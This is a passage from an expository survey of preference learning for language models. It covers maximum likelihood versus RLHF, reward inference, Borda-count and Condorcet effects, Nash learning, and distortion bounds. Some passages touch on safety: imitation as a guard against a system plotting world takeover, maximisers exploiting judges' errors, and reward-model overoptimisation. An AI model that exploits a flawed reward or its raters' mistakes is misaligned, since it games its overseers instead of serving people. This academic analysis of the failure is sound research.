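Researchers disagree about what training should preserve. Some regard a language model primarily as a model of a distribution over texts. They think the spread of its answers represents knowledge about what is likely, so the model shouldn't give only one answer, even if that answer is the best. Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading of RLHF fits this view because it treats the original distribution as a prior to update.

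Others regard the trained model as a decision-maker that should choose the best action. On this view, training is supposed to make the model collapse onto a good answer, and the KL penalty is mainly a practical aid to optimisation. If diversity is valuable, they argue, developers should put it in the objective instead of relying on the original model to supply it. This argument is more convincing for a system that acts in an environment than for one that people consult about what is known. The original model's distribution is also not an authoritative record of human opinion, since it reflects how often things appear in the training text, including mistakes.

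A reward model that scores one answer at a time can't penalise a lack of variety. When the request is for a coin flip, "heads" is an equally good answer even if the policy has already given it 99 times. To encourage diversity, the objective has to use the policy's probabilities, as preference matching does, or the reference model's, as MARA does, or score several answers together.

Developers would also have to decide what kind of variety they want. If the original model gives one of two acceptable answers 10% of the time and people prefer that answer 70% of the time, keeping the original distribution leaves the answer's share at 10%, preference matching raises it to 70%, and MARA sets it to 50%. Xiao and colleagues want preference matching only for prompts with no single correct answer, so developers would need a way to identify those prompts.

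## Do people's judgements carry the same information as their actions?

A person's demonstrations and comparisons can support different answers. For example, someone might salt wine stains out of habit but, after reading both answers, pick one that recommends detergent over one that recommends salt. People recognise good work they couldn't produce themselves. They also make slips they would correct if someone pointed them out, and do things they would rather not do, like scrolling on their phones at two in the morning.

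Maximum likelihood copies all of this in proportion to how often it happens. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) add in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the objective does not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. The loss rises by $\ln 2$ if a model gives half the probability it should to the correct name in a summary, and by the same amount if it does this to one of two interchangeable synonyms.

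*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of false statement that language models make. Most made-up facts are failures to reach the training objective, so better training should reduce them. But the objective rewards a model for repeating common misconceptions, even with unlimited data. When Nakano and colleagues asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, it predicted seven years of bad luck.

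### Three early comparisons

Three OpenAI projects from 2020 to 2022, all using models from the GPT-3 family, come closest to testing both kinds of data on the same people. They are Stiennon and colleagues' work on summarising Reddit posts, Nakano and colleagues' work on answering questions by searching the web through a text-only browser, and InstructGPT. Each project trained a model on demonstrations, then used comparisons to improve on it.

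| Project | Who wrote the demonstrations | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Reddit users, about their own posts | Hired labellers | Judges preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the Reddit users' 61% of the time. For a likelihood-trained model ten times larger, the figure was 43% |
| WebGPT | A pool of 56 contractors | The same pool | Judges preferred the reinforcement learning model to behaviour cloning 58% of the time |
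| InstructGPT | A team of about 40 contractors | The same team | Judges preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model about 73% of the time |

The Reddit project provides the least evidence on whether one person's actions and judgements agree, because different people wrote and judged the summaries. Reddit users wrote for the readers of their own posts, while labellers followed the researchers' definition of a good summary, one that faithfully conveys the post to someone who can't read the original. As its training objective would suggest, a likelihood-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did about as well as the Reddit users. Labellers gave full marks to 20% of its summaries and 23% of theirs, compared with 45% for an RLHF model of the same size. In comparisons with the Reddit users' summaries, judges also preferred the RLHF model's more often than the likelihood-trained model's, but about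 a third of that gap was explained by the RLHF model writing longer summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested whether a likelihood-trained model of how people write can predict which summary they prefer. When both summaries came from RLHF models, this model gave the preferred one the higher probability no more than half the time. Reward models picked the preferred summary 62% of the time. Making the likelihood-trained model larger didn't reliably help.

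WebGPT is a closer test. Five contractors supplied about half of the data, so many of the demonstrations and judgements probably came from the same few people. The instructions for demonstrating and judging also emphasised similar criteria. The best version of WebGPT drew 64 answers from the cloned model and kept the one with the highest reward. Judges preferred the selected answers to the cloned model's 68% of the time and to the contractors' own answers 56%.

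Nakano and colleagues take the 56% as a sign that human feedback was essential, because they wouldn't expect a model that copies people to beat them more than half the time. They concede that a less noisy copy might, and it could do so easily. If people write the better of two answers 70% of the time, a model that always gives the more common answer wins 65% of the time, counting ties as half. The comparison with the cloned model is therefore better evidence, but the 58% for reinforcement learning is a modest gain. The gap was originally larger, and much of it disappeared when the researchers tuned the cloned model's training length and sampling temperature.

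The comparisons also took more work. The 6,209 demonstrations took around 1,550 hours at about 15 minutes each, while the 21,548 comparisons took around 3,600 hours at 10 minutes each. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the number of demonstrations raised the cloned model's reward by about 0.13. If that trend continued, spending the 3,600 hours on more demonstrations would have raised it by about 0.22, enough to beat the original cloned model 56% of the time. This rough extrapolation suggests that much of reinforcement learning's small advantage came from extra labour. The 68% for choosing among 64 answers is harder to explain this way, although that method also takes far more computing. Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford enough high-quality demonstrations to run the equivalent test on summaries.

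InstructGPT has the largest gap, but its two datasets covered different prompts. Contractors wrote most of the 12,725 demonstration prompts, and only 1,430 came from customers. Customers supplied 26,584 of the 33,207 comparison prompts and all the prompts in the main test. The SFT model was therefore at a disadvantage unrelated to its objective. However, Ouyang and colleagues used the reward model to choose the final SFT model, so the baseline had already gained something from the comparisons. A separate group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original team did, so the gains over GPT-3 were not specific to the people who supplied the training data.

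None of these results shows how often contractors would have preferred another answer to their own. WebGPT even used separate sets of questions for demonstrations and comparisons. More recently, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, fitted a single reward model to both kinds of data, treating each good demonstration as preferable to whatever the model in training does. Combining the two often worked better than using one alone. But the researchers simulated the feedback, using an agent trained on the true reward to generate the demonstrations and a noisy reading of that reward to generate the comparisons. The experiments therefore test how efficiently a method can combine two sources that agree about the goal, whereas people's actions and judgements may not agree.

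### What people choose and what they want

More demonstrations don't help if people would disown what they did. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips but may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of reach. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl makes things worse.

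Their model of an online platform splits each user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive. If an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next item automatically. System 2 thinks ahead, but it decides whether to continue only when system 1 isn't interested. Let $p$ be the probability that an item appeals to system 1, and let $q$ be the probability, after each item, that system 2 would still benefit from another. An item that system 2 wants is worth $v$, and every item takes up time worth $W$. System 2 wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and system 1 then adds another $p/(1-p)$, so the average net value of a visit is

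$$\frac{v}{1-q} - W\left(\frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

Suppose that $v = 1.5$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.9$, so system 2 wants 10 items per visit.

| Chance that an item appeals to system 1 | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 4 |
| 80% | 14 | 1 |
| 90% | 19 | −4 |

System 2 also decides whether to visit, and it can foresee how a visit will go. In the last row, it decides not to visit. So if a platform makes its content steadily more tempting, people will stay longer and longer until they suddenly quit.

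Long visits aren't always bad. If system 2 wants 13 items and the content appeals to system 1 half the time, the visit also lasts 14 items, but its net value is 5.5 instead of 1. The platform can't tell these two visits apart by their length. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform only wants to make its users happy, so the harm comes entirely from inferring what people want from what they do.

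A maximum likelihood model could correctly predict the length of both kinds of visit, but treating length as a reward and optimising it causes problems. Comparisons don't automatically avoid this, because people can also use system 1 to choose between two answers. WebGPT's contractors spent about 10 minutes on each comparison, but someone tapping a thumbs-up button may react in a second. Judgements also depend on the instructions people are given. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same contractor could have given opposite verdicts on the same two answers.

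### Why inferring a reward needs a theory of error

In the tablecloth example, 60% of people recommend salt and the rest recommend detergent. Maximum likelihood can reproduce these figures without any account of why people choose as they do, but inferring a reward requires one. If people choose better options exponentially more often, as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes, salt has the higher reward by $\ln(60/40) \approx 0.41$. Suppose instead that, out of 100 people, 50 recommend salt out of habit and the other 50 choose according to the reward. Only 10 of the second group recommend salt, so detergent has the higher reward by $\ln(40/10) \approx 1.39$. Both theories fit the demonstrations perfectly, but a policy that maximises the inferred reward would recommend salt under the first and detergent under the second.

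The comparisons put detergent ahead by 0.85, and the demonstrations give the same figure if 43% of people act from habit. Treating this figure as correct assumes that habit affects what people write but not how they judge.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general. They describe a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skills and biases. Observing the person reveals only the resulting policy:

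$$\pi = p(R)$$

For any policy $\pi$ and any reward, some planner maps the reward to $\pi$. The simplest one ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. Watching the person for longer doesn't help identify the reward, because the proof already assumes that the observer can predict the person's actions perfectly. Those predictions are enough for a model that only has to imitate the person, but they are consistent with any reward.

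One might hope that the simplest explanation is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They argue that some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and would act this way whatever the reward.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and always succeeds.
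- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always fails.

An explanation we would find reasonable, with plausible goals and biases, takes a longer program. If we reverse its reward and add an instruction for the planner to reverse it back, the new explanation is almost as short and fits the behaviour equally well, but it attributes the opposite goals to the person.

Part of this argument is informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a reward requires normative assumptions about what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake. Behaviour alone can't supply these assumptions, although people constantly make them about one another and often agree. Kleinberg and colleagues make such an assumption when they treat system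 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences.

RLHF also depends on assumptions like this, since giving a verdict is an action. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people are more likely to choose the better answer. If they were more likely to choose the worse one, the same verdicts would imply the opposite rewards. Milder assumptions also affect the inferred rewards. If people prefer one answer 90% of the time, the standard Bradley–Terry model gives a reward gap of 2.2. Under Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time, the gap is 2.8. Both versions predict the same 90%, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the larger gap makes the odds of the preferred answer nearly 600 times higher in the optimal policy.

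### Do comparisons reflect rewards or decisions?

A reward model also needs an assumption about what people are judging. When Christiano and colleagues showed people short clips of a simulated robot, they assumed that people preferred the clip in which the robot earned more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by regret, which is how much a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, the formula is

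$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{reward during the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where $V^*$ is the most reward that anyone could still earn from a given position.

Suppose a robot loses one point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. In the first clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away. It earns −2 in both, so the usual model predicts people will be evenly split. The regret is 0 for the first clip. It is 4 for the second, because the robot wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model uses the same logistic formula as Bradley–Terry, with regret in place of reward, and predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

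Knox and colleagues describe two driving clips. One ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall. In the other, a car escapes a crash but scrapes the wall. The first car earns more reward during its clip because it hasn't crashed yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second clip.

Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences in a simple simulated grid. Regret predicted the preferences better than reward did, and fitting a reward on the assumption that preferences follow regret led to policies that matched people's interests more closely. The researchers also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to recover a reward with the same best policies as the true one, which the usual reward-based model doesn't guarantee.

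The regret model assumes that judges can recognise good decisions, which is harder in an unfamiliar task. In a task that involves chance, it also assumes that they ignore luck and count a winning lottery ticket as a bad purchase. The human experiment didn't test whether people ignore luck, because nothing in the grid world was random.

If the regret model is right, a person's judgement of a clip reflects their beliefs about what would happen next and what the best move would have been. This makes it more like a demonstration, which also shows what someone thinks is worth doing in a given position. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when developers assume the usual model but people judge by regret. The reward model then learns each action's advantage, which is how far the action falls short of the best one available. If it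 learned this perfectly, the mistake would not harm the policy, because the best action would always score zero and every other action would score less.

The two models agree when both clips start from the same position, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two complete answers to the same question meet these conditions, so the difference between them matters less for an ordinary chatbot than for a robot, or for an AI agent that people judge halfway through a task.

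### The case against mimicry

Copying what people do may seem safer than inferring a reward, which requires many assumptions. Paul Christiano considers this approach in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from his blog on AI control. A system that copies its user is attractive because it never does anything the user wouldn't do. For example, it won't devise an elaborate plan to take over the world unless the user would. It can also go beyond what people can do unaided, because the user can demonstrate tasks with the help of other AI systems.

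Christiano objects that machines and people have different abilities, so a machine usually can't copy a person exactly. Suppose a person stacks blocks in 3 seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. The robot should stack the blocks slowly, but the best imitation is to knock them over every time.

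Both directions of KL divergence lead to this result. The person never stacks slowly, so the reverse KL divergence is infinite if the robot ever does. If the robot always fails, the divergence is only $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. For maximum likelihood, suppose the robot manages a fast stack by luck once in a million attempts, whatever its policy. If it fails with probability $f$, the average log-likelihood of the person's attempts is

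$$0.95 \ln(10^{-6}) + 0.05 \ln f$$

Only the second term depends on the policy, and it is highest when $f$ is as large as possible. Slow stacking never appears in the demonstrations, so it adds nothing to this term.

Comparisons can provide the missing information, because anyone shown a stack built slowly and a collapsed pile will prefer the stack. But the usual RLHF pipeline could still fail here. If its reference model is an imitation model that never stacks slowly, the KL penalty rules out slow stacking, however high its reward.

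Christiano considers maximisation a sensible response, and the only one that researchers really understand. A system could infer the person's goal and pursue it, or maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. But maximisation also has risks, such as the system exploiting judges' errors, so Christiano also wants to fix the problems with imitation.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend imitation against six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator could cause human extinction. Their conclusion is compatible with the block-stacking example, in which the robot is useless but not dangerous. But the example weakens the claim that an imitator never does anything its user wouldn't do, because no user would knock the blocks over every time.

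Christiano himself gives the most direct reply to the objection. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the person performs the task in a way that the machine can copy. A second AI system, the evaluator, guesses whether the person or the machine made each attempt. Each tries to be mistaken for the other, but the person must always complete the task. If the task is stacking objects and the person finishes in 3 seconds, the evaluator can tell that it was the person, so the person learns to take 10 seconds. Once the person always stacks slowly, the evaluator can recognise the machine by its collapsed piles, so the machine learns to stack slowly too.

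No player in this game maximises a score for stacking blocks, so training is less likely to push the machine towards harmful ways of earning a high score. However, the machine can learn a behaviour only if it and the person can both perform it in ways that the evaluator can't tell apart. If the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the machine won't learn to move at all. The procedure also takes a lot of human work, and the person has to understand the evaluator well enough to know what would fool it. The resulting demonstrations would be useful for training a robot but misleading for predicting how people normally stack blocks.

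## What does each objective do when people disagree?

Someone asks a chatbot whether their city should replace parking spaces with cycle lanes. Answer A argues for the lanes, answer B argues against them, and answer C sets out both sides. Suppose the people who supply the training data rank the answers like this:

| Share of people | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | C | B |
| 35% | B | C | A |
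| 12.5% | C | A | B |
| 12.5% | C | B | A |

If everyone writes the answer they like best and picks the one they rank higher when comparing two, with no habits or mistakes interfering, each person's actions and judgements agree. The two objectives still produce very different models.

### Three answers, two models

Asked to write an answer, 40% of people give A, 35% give B and 25% give C. Maximum likelihood reproduces those shares.

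In comparisons, C beats A 60% of the time, because the 35% who favour B and the 25% who favour C all prefer it to A. C beats B 65% of the time (40% + 25%), and A beats B 52.5% of the time (40% + 12.5%). Now fit a Bradley–Terry model to equally many comparisons of each pair. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero shows that each answer's predicted wins must equal its actual wins:

$$\sigma(r_C - r_A) + \sigma(r_C - r_B) = 0.60 + 0.65 = 1.25$$

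$$\sigma(r_A - r_C) + \sigma(r_A - r_B) = 0.40 + 0.525 = 0.925$$

The equation for B follows from these two. With B's reward fixed at 0, the solution is about 0.136 for A and about 0.580 for C, so C ranks first.

When the reference model gives all three answers equally often, the RLHF optimum gives each one with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ the weights of A, B and C are 1.146, 1 and 1.786, so C's share is $1.786/3.932$, or 45%. At $\beta = 0.1$ the weights are the tenth powers of these, 3.9, 1 and 329, and C's share is 98.5%.

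| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| RLHF, even reference, β = 1 | 29.2% | 25.4% | 45.4% |
| RLHF, even reference, β = 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.3% | 98.5% |
| RLHF, maximum likelihood model as reference, β = 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.4% | 97.7% |

The trained model ends up giving almost only the answer that people give least often. Starting from a reference model that has learned the 40/35/25 split barely changes this.

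### What the pooled comparisons leave out

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has one reward, the same for every judge, and that judges disagree because they are unsure. In the example every judge is sure, and the splits come from differences between people. No set of rewards can match all three splits exactly. The log-odds of C over A (0.405) and of A over B (0.100) add up to 0.506, so a model that matches those two splits predicts that C beats B 62% of the time, not the 65% in the example.

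That error is small, and the best fit comes within about one percentage point of each split. The larger problem is that the fit leaves out the disagreement between people. A population of identical, indecisive people with rewards of 0.136, 0 and 0.580 would produce almost the same comparisons. A policy that always gave C would serve those people well, because C would be the best answer for each of them, but in the actual population C is the first choice of only one person in four.

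Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a verdict but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the judge was. They prove that a reward model fitted to such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. In the example, the averages are 62.5% for C, 46.25% for A and 41.25% for B. The theorem requires unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. It also assumes that the fitting includes a small penalty on large scores, so that a best fit always exists.

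In the equations above, the fit matches each answer's average win rate, and an answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent. The ranking by reward must therefore be the same as the ranking by average win rate.

Borda count, which ranks answers by their average win rate, can overrule a majority. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five labellers. Two rank the answers X, Y, Z, and three rank them Z, X, Y. Z beats each of the other answers 60% of the time. X beats Z only 40% of the time but always beats Y, so its average win rate is 70% and RLHF favours it. The fitted model predicts that X beats Z 58% of the time. Removing Y, which no labeller ranks first, would make Z the winner.

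The ranking also depends on which pairs people compare. If nobody had compared X with Y, Z would have come top. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proves that the fitted rewards depend on how often each pair appears whenever the Bradley–Terry model can't represent the preferences exactly. In the cycle-lane example, however, C comes top for any mixture of pairs.

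As Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If two of the three labellers who favour Z falsely claimed to prefer Y to X, X's average would fall to 50% and Z would win.

### Strength of preference

A comparison records which answer someone prefers, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers welfare by 1 unit for each of the 80% of students who don't need it, and raises it by 10 units for each of the other 20%. Students gain 1.2 units on average, but the information loses 80% of comparisons, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out. A maximum likelihood model would mention the grants as often as the people who wrote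 its demonstrations did.

If disagreement acts like random noise, independent and with the same distribution for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by their average value to people. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can recover this ranking in every case, even from unlimited comparisons. They also warn that taking strength of preference into account gives more influence to people with extreme views.

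Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. One version fits a mean and a variance, and another fits a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. Both use maximum likelihood on the same comparisons. A wide range indicates that some judges like the answer and others don't.

To test this, they used a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half of the pairs on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. The model's training data didn't include the criterion used for each pair. In the mean-and-variance version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, so the method had detected the hidden context.

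The researchers then scored each answer cautiously, by the bottom 1% of its range. They tested this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts, compared with 13% for the evenly spaced version with cautious scoring. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Without cautious scoring, the evenly spaced version preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time, so the improvement came from the cautious scoring.

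This experiment mixed two known criteria, which is simpler than a population with many opinions. Cautious scoring also wouldn't restore A and B in the cycle-lane example. If the model estimated the ranges correctly, cautious scoring would favour C even more strongly, because nobody ranks C last.

### When majorities go round in a circle

Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, known as a Condorcet cycle. A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward, just as it would if everyone were indifferent between them.

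Liu and colleagues prove that a reward can agree with every majority preference only if there are no such cycles. When they drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three answers at random, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. They also prove that a cycle somewhere among the answers is almost certain when there are many answers and at least three labellers, assuming each labeller picks a favourite at random by Luce's rule, then a favourite among the remaining answers, and so on.

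That result is less damaging to reward models than it sounds, because the cycles arise from using a small panel of labellers, which is a noisy sample of the population. Under Luce's rule, the chance of preferring one answer to another follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so the population as a whole has no cycles unless some answers are exactly tied.

Munos and colleagues' alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, does without rewards. They train a preference model that reads two answers together and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. They then look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

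$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a random person prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. Game theorists call the solution a Nash equilibrium. In the cycle above, a policy that always gives answer 1 loses to answer 3 two thirds of the time. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins half the time against any opponent.

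Munos and colleagues also show that the Nash policy can be more stable than the RLHF policy. In their example, three groups of people each care about a different pair of answers and have no preference within the other pairs. If the groups make up 31.3%, 34.3% and 34.3% of the population, RLHF without a penalty always gives the same answer. If the first group becomes slightly larger than the others, RLHF switches entirely to another answer. The Nash policy gives the three answers 34.3%, 34.3% and 31.3% of the time, and these shares change only slightly when the group sizes do.

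Nash learning doesn't help the minority in the cycle-lane example. C beats both A and B by a majority, so without a penalty the Nash policy always gives C. Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, the policy always gives a single answer if and only if that answer beats every other by a majority. With their five labellers it would give Z, the majority's favourite, instead of X. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that with two answers, Nash learning, like RLHF without a penalty, always gives the one that a bare majority prefers. Even when the Nash policy is a mixture of answers, its proportions depend on the margins of victory and need not match the share of people who favour each answer.

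Munos and colleagues tried the method on summarisation. A policy wrote one summary, and a blend of that policy and the reference model wrote another. The policy's reward was the predicted chance that people would prefer its summary. When PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, was used as the judge, it rated the best Nash version above an RLHF baseline about 60% of the time. The researchers caution that they didn't design the experiment to show which method is better. It also couldn't test how either method handles disagreement, because there was only one AI judge.

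### How far training can fall short of average welfare

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average welfare these methods can lose. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and assume that each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry model in which an answer's reward is its utility multiplied by a number $s$. This number, which they write as $\beta$ although it has nothing to do with the KL coefficient, measures how reliably people choose the answer that is better for them. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces, in the worst case. They prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

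$$D = \frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

If people choose their worst answer over their best 1% of the time, $s$ is about 4.6 and $D$ is 2.34. Even with unlimited users, the best possible guarantee is 43% of the achievable average.

To see where the loss comes from, suppose 2.3% of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from every other answer. The remaining 97.7% get 0 from the special answer and 0.01 from each of the others. The small group nearly always picks the special answer, while the large group picks it slightly less than half the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of answers splits 50–50 and no method can identify the special answer. Yet its average utility is 0.023, which is 2.34 times the 0.0098 average for each of the others.

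The guarantee gets worse as people become more reliable. People make more mistakes when two answers are nearly equal, so the frequency of mistakes shows how close the answers are. Someone who never errs makes the same choice whether the difference is small or large.

| Method | Policy free to leave the reference model | Limit on KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | $D$ | $D$ |
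| RLHF and DPO | Above $D$, at most $D^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $s$ |

At $s = 4.6$, $D^2$ is about 5.5. A KL limit creates a further problem for RLHF, which follows from Gölz and colleagues' construction with three answers. Suppose 96% of users get a utility of 0.22 from answer *a*, 0 from *b* and 1 from *c*, while the other 4% get 1 from *b* and 0 from *a* and *c*. Almost all the comparisons involve *c*, which wins nearly every time. But *b* beats *c* 4.9% of the time, because of its few supporters, and *a* beats *c* only 4.6% of the time, so *b* gets a higher reward than *a*. If the reference model almost never produces *c*, the policy has to choose between *a* and *b*, and RLHF picks *b*. Yet in a direct comparison people would choose *a* over *b* 70% of the time, and the average utility of *a* is five times as high.

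Nash learning avoids this error because it uses the direct comparison between *a* and *b*. If developers choose the two answers in each pair jointly instead of independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound, even for a fixed $s$.

These results describe worst cases and don't estimate what happens to ordinary chatbots. The exponential result relies on comparing answers that the reference model rarely gives. In practice, developers often collect comparisons of answers from the reference model or a similar one. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers are drawn from the same distribution as the reference model's.

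### Is the compromise a good answer?

A shared chatbot often gives people answers that they would not have written themselves. If the cycle-lane policy knows nothing about the user, the chances of a good or bad match are:

| Policy | User gets their first choice | User gets their last choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood (40/35/25) | 34.5% | 37.4% |
| Always A | 40% | 47.5% |
| Always C | 25% | 0% |

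The maximum likelihood model gives more than a third of users the answer they like least. A user who opposes the lanes has a 40% chance of reading an argument for them. RLHF avoids this by giving answer C almost every time, which is a good reason to prefer RLHF for a public assistant.

C is also best on average if people value it enough as a second choice. Suppose everyone gets 1 from their first choice and 0 from their last, people who favour A or B get $v$ from C, and people who favour C get almost nothing from the other two. A then averages 0.40 and C averages $0.25 + 0.75v$, so C is better if $v$ is above 0.2. If $v$ is 0.9, C averages 0.93 and the maximum likelihood mixture averages 0.51. If $v$ is 0.1, C averages 0.33, the mixture 0.36 and A 0.40. People's rankings are the same in both cases, so RLHF would choose C in both.

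The mixture's average welfare can't exceed that of its best answer, so average welfare can't justify reproducing the 40/35/25 split. The case for reproducing it is much stronger when the aim is to describe people, as in predicting an opinion survey, because the RLHF model would make almost everyone look neutral even though three quarters of people have taken a side. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* argues for proportional policies on other grounds, including that a tiny shift in opinion shouldn't reverse what a model says.

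*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) gives these aims separate names. A model has Overton pluralism if it presents the whole range of reasonable views, distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, and steerable pluralism if it can faithfully adopt a particular view on request. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that these aims need different evidence. Testing distributional pluralism requires knowing how often people give each answer, while testing Overton pluralism requires a list of views that people consider relevant or defensible, however rare.

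There is some evidence that chatbot training moves models from giving different views in different answers to giving several views in each answer. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence. The base model mostly argued for one side, while the chat model much more often presented both. The chat model's answers varied less from one sample to the next, but each contained a wider range of information. The chat model had been through SFT as well as RLHF, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the change. Developers can also train models directly to give several views in one answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a single small model to do this, whereas an earlier system needed several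 models and a summariser.

A compromise is less attractive when the chatbot knows something about the user. If half of users get a value of 1 from one answer and 0 from another, and the other half get the reverse, every fixed mixture of the two averages 0.5, while giving each user the answer they value more averages 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to possibly overlapping groups that developers name in advance. Their method learns one policy whose answers depend on the user's groups, and they prove that it achieves Gölz and colleagues' best possible guarantee for every group at once.

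They tested the new method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. For each of six groups, they divided the value of the best fixed mixture for that group by the value of what the group received, so a higher ratio is worse. The worst group's ratio averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning, which learns one policy from everyone's pooled comparisons. Serving all four coffees equally often, with no learning, gave 1.12, so the worst-served group did better with that than with ordinary Nash learning.

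## What happens when the learned reward is wrong?

Every reward model makes errors because it learns from a limited number of comparisons. SFT models make errors too, but a reward model error of the same size can do far more damage once developers train a policy to maximise the reward.

Suppose a reference model gives 1,000 different answers to a prompt equally often. One is wrong and should get a reward of −1, and the others should get 0. The reward model gives the wrong answer +1 instead. A random pair of answers includes the wrong one only 0.2% of the time, so the mistake raises the reward model's average loss by about 0.001. But at $\beta = 0.1$, RLHF multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the optimal policy gives it 96% of the time. An SFT model that gave the same answer twice as often as it should would give it 0.2% of the time.

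Underrating a good answer is almost harmless, because the policy drops that answer and still has plenty of others. But optimisation favours whichever answers the reward model overrates, so errors in the reward don't average out. The overrated answers are often unlike any in the comparisons, so no data corrected their reward. Maximum likelihood averages its errors over the human data. A policy that puts 1% of its probability on answers nobody writes loses about 0.01 in average log-likelihood, and it gives those answers 1% of the time.

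### Choosing the best of 1,000 answers

The simplest way to optimise a learned reward is best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. WebGPT used $n = 64$. Suppose the learned reward is the sum of an answer's true quality and the reward model's error, which are independent and each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The learned reward has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning answer scores about $3.24 \times 1.41 \approx 4.6$. Quality and error have equal variance, so on average each contributes half of that score, or about 2.3. Choosing by true quality would have given an answer with a quality of about 3.2.

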